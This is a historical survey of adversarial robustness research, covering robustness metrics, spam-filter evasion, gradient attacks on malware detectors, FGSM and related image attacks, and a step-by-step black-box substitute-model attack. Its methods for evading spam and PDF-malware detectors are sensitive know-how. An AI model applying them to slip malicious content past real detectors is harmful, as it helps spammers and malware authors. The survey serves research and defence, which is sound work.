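# A history of adversarial robustness research, from evasion attacks to certified training and scaling studies

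## What an adversarial example is and how robustness is measured

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct outputs when someone deliberately changes its inputs to make it fail. An input changed in this way is an adversarial example. In the standard case, an attacker alters a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that labeled the original correctly gives the altered version a wrong label. Researchers have studied the problem since 2004, at first in spam filters and later mostly in image classifiers, to learn why models fail this way and how to build models that do not.

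*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives several reasons for evaluating robustness. Some systems face real attackers, such as spammers. The performance gap between people and machines is also far wider on attacked images than on ordinary ones, which suggests that the two reach their decisions differently. Finally, attacks are good at finding rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, whereas a deliberate search may well find one.

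### Scores, margin and loss

A classifier is a function. It takes an input x, which for an image is the list of its pixel values, and computes a score for every class. The class with the highest score is the model's answer. Write y for the correct class and z_j(x) for the score of class j. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x) = z_y(x) − max z_j(x), where j runs over all classes except y.

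If a model gives a picture of a cat scores of 4.1 for cat, 2.6 for dog and −1.0 for ship, the margin is 4.1 − 2.6 = 1.5, and the answer is correct because the margin is positive. If an attacker changes the pixels so that the scores become 3.0, 3.2 and −1.0, the margin falls to 3.0 − 3.2 = −0.2 and the model wrongly answers "dog".

The loss is a number that grows as the scores fit the correct answer less well, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower it. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. Each class's probability is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these values over all classes. In the cat example, the attack lowers the probability of the correct class from about 0.81 to 0.45, which raises the loss from about 0.21 to 0.81. An attacker who can compute how the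 loss changes with each pixel's value knows whether to increase or decrease that value to raise the loss. Most attacks on image classifiers work this way, though some use the margin instead of the loss.

### The formal definition

Carlini and colleagues state the usual definition. Given a natural input x, a measure of distance D and a small number ε, an input x′ is an adversarial example if

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′.

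The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that the attacker may make. Definitions of an adversarial example vary slightly. Many papers also require that the model classify the original x correctly, and some count x′ as adversarial whenever the model labels it differently from x, whether or not that label is correct.

A classifier is robust at a single input if no such x′ exists. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) call a classifier ε-robust at x if every input within distance ε of x receives the same class as x. For an image that the model labels correctly, the margin gives an equivalent test. If the margin stays above zero at every point within the budget, the model gives the correct class at all of them (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Robustness at that image therefore depends on the lowest margin within the budget, which attacks bound from above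 and proofs bound from below.

The definition assumes that a change smaller than ε does not change the true class, as judged by people. If an attacker has turned a 3 into something any reader would take for an 8, a classifier that labels it "8" is correct. Researchers call such a picture an invalid adversarial image.

### Norms, budgets and datasets

The distance D is usually a norm of the difference between the two images. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

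Suppose a picture has three grey pixels with the values 100, 150 and 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. One attacker adds 8 to the first two and subtracts 8 from the third. This change has size 8 in the ℓ∞ norm and √(8² + 8² + 8²), about 13.9, in the ℓ2 norm. A second attacker adds 12 to the third pixel only, a change of size 12 in both norms. The first change is smaller in ℓ∞ but larger in ℓ2. Attacks under an ℓ∞ limit therefore tend to spread faint changes over the whole picture, whereas an ℓ2 limit leaves room for a strong change in a few places.

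Three collections of images recur throughout the research. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The version of ImageNet usually used for classification contains more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

For CIFAR-10, the common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. Software normally divides pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, so the budget lets each value change by at most 8 of the 255 steps in either direction, about 3% of the range. A value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. A colour pixel has three values, one for red, one for green and one for blue, and the attacker may change all of them in every pixel at once. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the field's public leaderboard, sets this budget and an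 ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. Researchers allow much larger ℓ∞ budgets on MNIST, where most pixels are close to pure black or white. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests budgets from 0.1 to 0.25.

The two CIFAR-10 budgets cover different sets of images, so a robustness figure for one does not carry over to the other. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. An attacker who changes every value by the full 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker can also stay within the ℓ2 budget by changing a single value by half its range, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget.

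### Threat models

A robustness percentage means little unless readers know what the attacker could do. Researchers specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes in a threat model. Carlini and colleagues call for one even where nobody expects a real attacker, because without it no experiment could contradict the claim that a defence works. The threat model also defines what counts as breaking a defence. To refute a claim of robustness to ℓ2 changes of length up to 1.5, a critic has to find adversarial examples within that length. Examples found under some other norm may be worth knowing about, but they do not refute the claim.

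*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls an attack untargeted if it succeeds whenever the model's answer differs from y, and targeted if it succeeds only when the answer is a class the attacker picked in advance. In security work, often only one kind of error matters. A malware writer wants the detector to pass a malicious program as harmless and has no use for a harmless program being flagged as malicious.

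An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can only send it inputs and see the outputs, or practise on a substitute model. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its parameters. White-box access is unrealistic for many deployed systems, but it has become the most common test setting. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that this is because it permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement. Carlini and colleagues also support it with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a designer should assume the attacker knows how the system works. A defence may still keep a small secret, like a cipher's key, if the defender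 can replace it easily and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random noise at each prediction meets these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, since an attacker can recover the vector by subtraction.

A norm with a budget is only one way to define the permitted changes. Someone who disguises malware, for example, may rewrite as much of the file as they like so long as the program still does its harm. Carlini and colleagues call norm-based threat models "highly limited" as a picture of real threats, but defend them as precise and argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. This defence is reasonable, but a model that withstands small changes may still fail when someone rotates the image or shifts its colours.

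The attacks described so far target a finished model, but the wider field of adversarial machine learning includes others. In November 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft taxonomy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of a system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) said in its announcement that the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, meaning systems that take actions of their own. For image classifiers, the older distinction by stage is still the one that matters. The preceding edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) places evasion attacks at the deployment stage, when the attacker modifies the inputs to a trained model, and poisoning attacks at the training stage, when the attacker tampers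 with the training data or the model itself. Adversarial examples are a form of evasion. A spammer who rewords a message to get past a filter is also carrying out an evasion attack, while one who plants misleading messages in the filter's training data is carrying out a poisoning attack.

### Upper and lower bounds

Researchers measure a model's performance on a test set, a collection of labelled inputs held out from training. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method solves it in general without computing time growing explosively with the size of the network. Random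 sampling does not help, because robust accuracy depends on the worst point within the budget, not a typical one. Researchers therefore look for upper and lower bounds on the true value.

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, for a clean accuracy of 90%. A tester attacks those 90 images and finds adversarial examples for 40 of them. The attack fails on the other 50, so robust accuracy under this attack is 50%. The 10 images that the model got wrong from the start count as failures throughout, since an attacker does not need to change them. The tester then runs a verification method on the 50 images that withstood the attack and proves for 35 of them that no change within the budget alters the label, so certified accuracy is 35%.

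The attack found an adversarial example for each of the 40 broken images, so the true figure cannot exceed 50%. Each of the 35 proved images is robust to every attack within the budget, including those not yet invented, so the true figure cannot be below 35%. The remaining 15 images are undecided. They may be robust even though the verification method could not prove it, or they may have adversarial examples that the attack missed. Without any change to the model, a better attack might break 5 of them and lower the upper bound to 45%, and a better verification method might prove 4 of the others robust and raise the lower bound to 39%.

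A weak attack therefore gives a loose upper bound. Croce and colleagues warn that a badly chosen step size or too few steps can make a fragile model look robust. For this reason, their leaderboard runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on every entry and also accepts lower figures from anyone who finds a stronger attack. One early entry scored 64.64% under AutoAttack and 64.58% after its designers added another attack. Such a small drop is reassuring, but it does not rule out a stronger attack.

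The lower bound depends just as much on the method of proof. Verification methods usually replace the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger, simpler set, and check that the correct class has the highest score throughout that set. If the set is too large, the check fails for images that are in fact robust. Maleki and colleagues give the example of an MNIST image of an 8. With a loose version of one method, they could not rule out that the score for "2" would exceed the score for "8" by up to 0.04. They proved the image robust with a tighter version, which showed that the score for "8" always stays at least 0.18 ahead.

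Their results for a small two-layer network show how much this can matter over a whole test. The upper bound was 48%. A slow, tight verification method certified 22% of the images in 156 minutes, partly because it failed to reach an answer on some of them. Running a fast, loose method first and using the slow one only on the remaining images raised the certified share to 36% and cut the time to 72 minutes. The network's true figure is therefore between 36% and 48%, so the 22% result understated it by at least 14 percentage points.

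Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can be wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that the model also labels correctly. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds only under the assumptions of the method that produced it. Some methods give certificates that hold only with high probability. Most papers use "empirical robustness" for what an attack measures, but Maleki and colleagues use "empirical robust accuracy" for the certified share, so similar terms can refer to an upper bound in one paper and a lower bound in another.

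## Evading spam filters and malware detectors, 2004–2013

Spammers earn money only when their messages get past the filter, and they were attacking learned classifiers before researchers began studying the problem. John Graham-Cumming (2003), of the POPFile spam-filter project, listed the tricks then in use, including putting random words before the advertisement.

The trick targeted naive Bayes filters, the most popular design of the time. Such a filter learns from labelled mail how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. Each word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of these two frequencies, so words typical of spam have positive weights and words typical of legitimate mail have negative ones. The filter is a linear classifier because it adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

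Suppose a spam filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds 1.0. A message with the words "pills" (1.3), "cheap" (0.9) and "offer" (0.8) scores 3.0 and is blocked. The spammer then appends "meeting" (−0.9), "thesis" (−0.7) and "regards" (−0.6), which together lower the score by 2.2 to 0.8. The message now passes with its original text unchanged. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, wrote that spammers could get past a Bayesian filter only by using more good words or fewer bad ones.

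The programmer Paul Graham had argued in 2002 that adding innocent words to spam would fail, because the most innocent words, such as friends' names, differ for every recipient and spammers cannot know them. Graham-Cumming tested this on POPFile and presented the results at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004. Adding random words got only 0.04% of the spam through, as *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) recounts. The other attack used feedback. Graham-Cumming sent one user 10,000 messages with random words, each with a remote image that revealed whether the message had arrived, and trained a second Bayesian filter on the results. This produced a small set of words that would get spam past the first filter. Graham-Cumming called the attack impractical, and blocking remote images stops it. In an online discussion that February, Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification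 breaker*, reported another source of such words. Of the uncommon words that appeared near the target's address on the web, the filter treated about 40% as purely innocent.

### Filter and spammer as players in a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modeled this contest as a game. The spammer loses utility for each feature changed and gains a fixed amount when a spam message gets through. In their experiments, the spammer gained 20 for each such message and lost 1 for each word added, so the spammer would add up to 20 words to get a message through and leave it unchanged if it needed more. The filter's operator gained 1 for each correct decision, lost 1 for each spam message let through, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the experiment, for each legitimate message blocked.

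The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the score below the threshold. The filter then anticipates those changes. When a message x′ arrives, it estimates how likely a spammer is to have produced it by adding up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into x′:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), where x runs over all messages for which the spammer's best move is x′.

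A message that slips just under the old threshold because it contains a few very innocent words therefore becomes suspicious.

Dalvi and colleagues tested an ordinary naive Bayes filter and an adversary-aware one on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the smallest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. Once the spammer could add words, it missed all 481. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. A spammer who could only replace words with synonyms got 408 messages past the ordinary filter and 164 past the adversary-aware one.

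That near-complete recovery depends on the spammer playing the strategy the filter expects. It also assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer believes the filter is still the ordinary one. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for more rounds, with the spammer fitting a new naive Bayes model to the current filter's decisions each time, the filter's payoff alternated between two values. The filter came to associate words the spammer used heavily in one round with spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and the association then disappeared.

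### Learning a filter by querying it

A real spammer does not know the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much an attacker could do by submitting messages and seeing which ones the filter blocks. Their attacker has an ideal message xᵃ, the one with the best sales pitch, and wants a version that passes at the lowest cost:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|, where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i.

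If every change costs 1 and the features record only whether each word is present, the cost is the number of words added or removed.

The attacker starts from a legitimate message that passes the filter and lists every word in which it differs from the ideal spam. The algorithm undoes these differences one at a time, queries the filter, and keeps each change that still lets the message through. It also tries to replace two differences with a single new one. When neither move works, the message has at most twice as many differences as the best possible one. If some passing message had fewer than half as many, one of its differences would have to lower the spam score by more than two of the current differences combined, and the algorithm would already have made that swap. Lowd and Meek also proved that finding out which words affect the filter's decisions can be NP-hard in this setting. An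 attacker can therefore evade a filter efficiently without working out its weights.

They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The maximum entropy filter, also known as logistic regression, chooses its weights directly to separate the two classes. With a list of 1,000 common English words, the typical attack needed 34 changes and about 25,000 queries against naive Bayes, and 12 changes and about 10,000 queries against maximum entropy. No attack used more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a usable starting point, which were about 16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy with all word lists pooled.

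Querying a filter many times makes little sense for one message, but a spammer can reuse a good word list millions of times. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) therefore measured how many added words would get half of the currently blocked spam through. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because spammers had already used so many of them. Words that were common in news articles or Usenet posts but rare in spam worked without any queries. An attacker who could query the filter could either take the first good words found or keep searching for the best ones.

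| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No queries | 112 words | 149 words |
| First good words found | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Best good words | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody attacked it, but adding nine words to a message was enough to defeat it. It had learned very large negative weights for a few words, which counted as strong evidence that a message was legitimate. The word with the most negative weight supplied 63% of the weight needed to disguise a typical spam message, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Shrinking the weights made attacks harder, but the filter remained more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

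Lowd and Meek found that retraining was the only effective remedy. Attacks with the best word lists cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining on data that included attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attacks. This defense lasts only if operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words, and Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that operators can.

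### A taxonomy and a worst-case defence

By 2006 there were enough different attacks to need sorting. Marco Barreno and colleagues did this in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, and Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, still build their threat model on the result. The taxonomy classifies an attack along three axes:

- **Influence.** Poisoning attacks are called causative, and evasion attacks exploratory.
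- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets something malicious through. An availability attack causes so many errors that legitimate users can no longer rely on the system.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack aims at particular inputs or users, and an indiscriminate one at any of them.

Adding good words to spam is an exploratory integrity attack. Graham-Cumming describes a causative attack from 2004, in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd put common English words into the spam used for training. In one test, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67%, because the filter had come to associate ordinary words with spam. Biggio and Roli use the term "error-specific" for what image researchers call a targeted attack, one that aims at a chosen wrong class.

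The same year, Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis published an early defence built for the worst case, *Nightmare at Test Time*. Their attacker may delete up to K features from each example, and training minimises the loss that remains after the most damaging deletion:

minimise over w: Σᵢ max loss(w, xᵢ with at most K features deleted, yᵢ), where w is the list of weights.

Suppose a spam message has three words with weights of 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the threshold is again 1.0. Deleting the first word lowers the score from 3.0 to 0.6, so the message passes. If each word had a weight of 1.0, deleting any one would leave a score of 2.0, and the filter would still block the message. This kind of training therefore spreads the weight over many features. Adversarial training later used the same nested form, with small pixel changes instead of deletions.

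### Gradient attacks on non-linear classifiers

According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), earlier evasion methods handled only linear classifiers or those that enclose one class in a convex region. This excluded most neural networks and left open the possibility that curved decision boundaries would be harder to evade. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues gave a method for any classifier whose score has a usable gradient. They simulated attacks because they thought the constraints on real attackers were too complicated for the existing game-theoretic models.

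Let g(x) be the classifier's score, positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and looks for the input with the lowest score within a maximum distance:

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

An attacker could evade the classifier by barely crossing the decision boundary, but the operator could undo that by adjusting the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues therefore have the attacker lower the score as far as the distance limit allows. Earlier work by Dalvi and colleagues and by Lowd and Meek instead sought the smallest change that would evade the classifier.

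Following g downhill can fail, however. A classifier's score means little in regions where it saw no training data. There the score may be flat, or the attacker's copy of the classifier may disagree with the real one. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that draws the attack towards regions where legitimate examples are dense:

minimise F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h), subject to the same distance limit.

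The mimicry term sums over n legitimate examples xᵢ known to the attacker. The function k is close to 1 when x is near xᵢ and falls towards 0 as the distance grows, at a rate set by h. A larger λ makes the attack imitate legitimate inputs more closely but take a less direct path.

To minimize F, the attacker computes its gradient at the current point, takes a step of fixed length in the direction that lowers F, and moves back to the edge of the permitted region if the step leaves it. The attacker repeats this until a step barely lowers F. An attacker who does not know the classifier collects similar data, labels it by querying the target if possible, trains a surrogate classifier on it, and runs the same procedure on the surrogate.

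The first experiment used MNIST digits and a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the training examples of both classes. Biggio and colleagues trained it on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s, then changed a 3 until the model labelled it 7. They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels across the 784 pixels, the equivalent of turning about 20 pixels from black to white. Without the mimicry term, the altered digit looked only slightly like a 7, but the model still labelled it 7. With the term weighted at λ = 10, the digit looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

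The second experiment, which was closer to real use, tested detectors that looked for malicious PDF files by counting about 100 structural keywords in each file. Adding an object to a PDF is easy, but removing one can corrupt the file, so the attacker could only raise the counts, by up to 50 keywords in all. The team used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, and set every detector to a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

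Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade the linear support vector machine. A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so the attack kept raising the count of the keyword with the most helpful weight, usually "/Linearized", until it reached the cap of 100, then moved to the next. Support vector machines with curved boundaries took somewhat more additions to evade. An attacker who trained a surrogate on only 100 files did almost as well as one who knew the detector completely.

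Neural networks at first looked much more robust because their scores were nearly flat for many malicious files, so the gradient gave the attack no direction and it stopped after a few steps. Adding the mimicry term (λ = 500) gave it a direction, and it then evaded the networks much more often. The apparent robustness reflected only the failure of one search method, a problem that later researchers named gradient masking. The mimicry term hindered the attack on the linear machine, where following the score's gradient alone already worked.

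Biggio and colleagues suggested penalising classifiers that label empty regions as legitimate, or adding the generated attacks to the training set. They expected that either change would raise the number of false alarms.

### When the field began

Biggio and Roli date the first seminal work on adversarial machine learning to 2004, with Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek. They also point to a 2007 workshop on the subject at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and to an annual security workshop that held its tenth edition in 2017. Many deep-learning papers instead date the subject from 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to images fool deep networks. Biggio and Roli call this date a misconception and argue that deep-learning researchers had been rediscovering known phenomena.

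Biggio and Roli have a stake in the matter because they co-wrote the 2013 paper, but the record supports their main point. Evasion, attacks by query, surrogate models, threat models and gradient descent under a distance limit were all in print before the work on deep networks became known. Their starting date is less certain, since Graham-Cumming presented the POPFile attack seven months before Dalvi and colleagues published, and Biggio and Roli themselves mention still earlier work in which Matsumoto and colleagues fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers. Nobody had yet shown that a highly accurate image classifier fails on pictures that look unchanged to people, which is the finding that made the subject famous. Spammers and malware writers did not need invisible changes, and Biggio and colleagues limited the size of their changes but did not test whether anyone would notice them.

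The older work also modeled attackers' motives and constraints more literally. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, the spammer disguises only spam, because nobody gains from disguising legitimate mail, and stops when the disguise costs more than the sale is worth. The PDF attacker has to keep the file working. Lowd and Meek counted queries because a spammer has to send every one of them. Most later research on images instead measured the size of a change with a norm and capped it at a fixed ε. Under that convention, any image may be attacked, changes within the limit carry no penalty, and the attacker usually knows the whole model. This made results from different laboratories comparable, but a robustness figure no longer indicated what an attack would cost or whether anyone would have a reason to carry it out.

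## Small perturbations that fool deep networks, 2013–2016

By 2013 the most accurate image classifiers were deep neural networks. These pass an image through a series of layers made of units, each of which adds up its inputs with learned weights and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that, for every network they studied and every image they tried, they could make a nearly identical image that looked unchanged but that the network got wrong. They altered photographs of a school bus, a dog and other subjects until AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, labelled all of them "ostrich". The average change across 64 such images was about 0.65% of the range of pixel values.

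### The optimisation attack

Biggio and colleagues had fixed the distance and pushed the score as low as it would go. Szegedy and colleagues instead fixed the wrong label t and looked for the smallest change r that produces it:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = t, with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here f(x) is the label that the network gives to x. A label jumps abruptly from one class to another, so an optimiser has no slope to follow. The attack therefore replaces the condition on the label with the loss for the target class, which changes smoothly:

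minimise c‖r‖₂ + loss(x + r, t), with the same limits on pixel values.

The constant c controls how heavily the attack penalises changes to the image. If c is too high, the best r is too small to change the label, but if it is too low, the network classifies the image as t after a larger change than necessary. The attack tries a series of values and keeps the one that gives the smallest change that still produces t. For each value it runs L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates a function's curvature from its gradients at recent steps. The version used is "box-constrained", meaning that it keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. It finds a good solution but not necessarily the best one, because the loss of a deep network has many local minima.

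Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial perturbations. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to MNIST digits that people could hardly read them, a network still labelled about half of them correctly. It labelled none of the adversarial digits correctly, although people could read these easily.

### Transfer to other networks

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, which researchers call transfer. To measure it, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same design as A, on the second. Adversarial examples made for A, with an average change of about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, fooled B 26.2% of the time and C 5.9% of the time. Random noise of the same size caused error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%.

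At that size, transfer was modest, especially to a network trained on different data. It became much stronger when the team kept the direction of each change but scaled its size up to 0.1. The error rate rose to 98% for B and 43% for C, while noise of the same size produced error rates below 3%.

### The first explanation

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of very low probability, and compared these examples to the rational numbers. A number drawn at random is almost never rational, yet every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, a test set would almost never contain an adversarial example, though one lies near almost every test image. Others speculated that the pockets came from the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps made worse by overfitting.

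Szegedy and colleagues also calculated upper limits on how much each layer could amplify a change, and found them large. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), slides from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, called this unpersuasive, because such a limit describes a network's behaviour over all inputs rather than near a particular image. David Choi, an audience member, wondered whether the effect was a general property of very high-dimensional spaces. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies close to its surface, so most images might lie close to some decision boundary.

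### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks were vulnerable to adversarial examples because they were too linear. Softmax regression, a linear classifier with no hidden layers, also had adversarial examples, which was one reason to doubt the older view that non-linearity caused them.

A linear classifier's score is w·x, the sum of all input values multiplied by their weights. Adding a change η to the input adds w·η to the score. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker gains most by raising every value with a positive weight by ε and lowering every value with a negative weight by ε. If there are n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, the score moves by

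ε Σ|wᵢ| = εmn.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. If every weight has size 0.01, changing one value by the usual budget of 8/255 shifts the score by at most about 0.0003. But an attacker can make all 3,072 shifts point the same way, so that they add up to about 0.96. If the attacker instead raises or lowers each value by 8/255 at random, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical effect (the standard deviation, εm√n) is about 0.017. Both changes have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, but the aligned one has about 55 times the effect.

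Suppose the classifier labels a picture "cat" when its score is above zero, and one picture scores 0.5. The aligned change flips the label. A random change would flip it only if its effect were almost 29 times the typical size, which will not happen in practice. This is why a model can tolerate noise well and still fail against a deliberate change of the same size.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough for small perturbations to fool them. Designers had chosen units such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise, because nearly linear networks are easier to train.

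### The fast gradient sign method

The argument leads directly to an attack. Let L(x) be the loss of a network on an image x with its correct label. For a small change η,

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + ∇L·η,

where the gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises with each input value. The network's loss now looks like the linear score above, with the gradient in place of the weights. The same reasoning gives the best change within an ℓ∞ budget, which is ε times the sign of each entry of the gradient:

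x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes each input value by ε in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient. If the gradient at three input values is 0.2, −0.05 and 0.9, the attacker raises the first and third by ε and lowers the second by ε. The size of each gradient entry does not matter, because an ℓ∞ limit lets every value change by the full amount. FGSM needs only one gradient calculation, about as much work as one training step on that image, whereas L-BFGS needs many.

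In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they changed each pixel value by 0.007, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On MNIST, with changes of a quarter of the pixel range (ε = 0.25), the attack raised the error rate of a softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network, a deep network built from nearly linear units, to 89.4%. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Changes of this size are visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

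The linear view also offers an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models. If the direction of a change matters more than its endpoint, the change can work on any model whose gradient points roughly the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task resemble the linear classifier for that task. To test this, they attacked a deep maxout network and tried the resulting examples on two simpler models, a softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only near particular points. When the softmax classifier was also wrong, it predicted the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. When the RBF network was also wrong, their predictions matched 54.3% of the time.

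They also tested two rival ideas. The first was that adversarial examples come from quirks of individual networks, so averaging over many networks should remove them. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% on examples made to fool the whole ensemble, and 87.9% on examples made to fool just one member. The second was that a network would resist attack if it learned to model the digits themselves, not only their labels. A network trained this way still got 97.5% of the attacked digits wrong.

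### Smaller changes and fewer pixels

FGSM always uses the whole perturbation budget, so it does not show how close an image lies to the decision boundary. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) instead minimised the ℓ2 size of the change needed to alter the label. For a linear classifier with two classes, the smallest such change has a size equal to the score divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector. DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes.

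On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations were about a fifth as long as FGSM's. They were about as long as L-BFGS's, but took 1.1 seconds per image to compute instead of more than 50. On GoogLeNet, they were about 1/25 as long as FGSM's. Measuring ℓ2 length favours DeepFool over FGSM, which works within an ℓ∞ limit, but the comparison still shows that a single gradient step can greatly overstate a network's robustness.

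*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) presents a saliency-map attack that tries to change as few pixels as possible. The attack calculates how each pixel affects every class score, then picks the pair of pixels that most raises the target class's score while lowering the others. It sets both pixels to their maximum value and repeats. On MNIST it produced the chosen wrong digit 97.10% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, about 32 out of 784.

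### Attacking a model through a substitute

All these attacks need the network's gradients, which the owner of a remote service does not reveal. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used transfer to get around this. Biggio and colleagues had trained their surrogate detectors on files they collected. The new attack starts from only a few images and generates the rest, using nothing but the labels that the target returns:

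1. Collect a small set of suitable images, such as ten of each digit, and have the target label them.
2. Train a substitute network on these labels.
3. For each image, calculate the direction in which the substitute's score for the target's label changes, and take a small step along the signs of that gradient. This gives a new image and doubles the set.
4. Have the target label the new images, train the substitute again, and repeat the last two steps several times.
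5. Attack the substitute with FGSM and send the results to the target.

The gradient step concentrates the queries where the substitute's output changes fastest, which is where labels are most useful for learning the target's decision boundaries. Substitutes trained on random noise images learned nothing useful.

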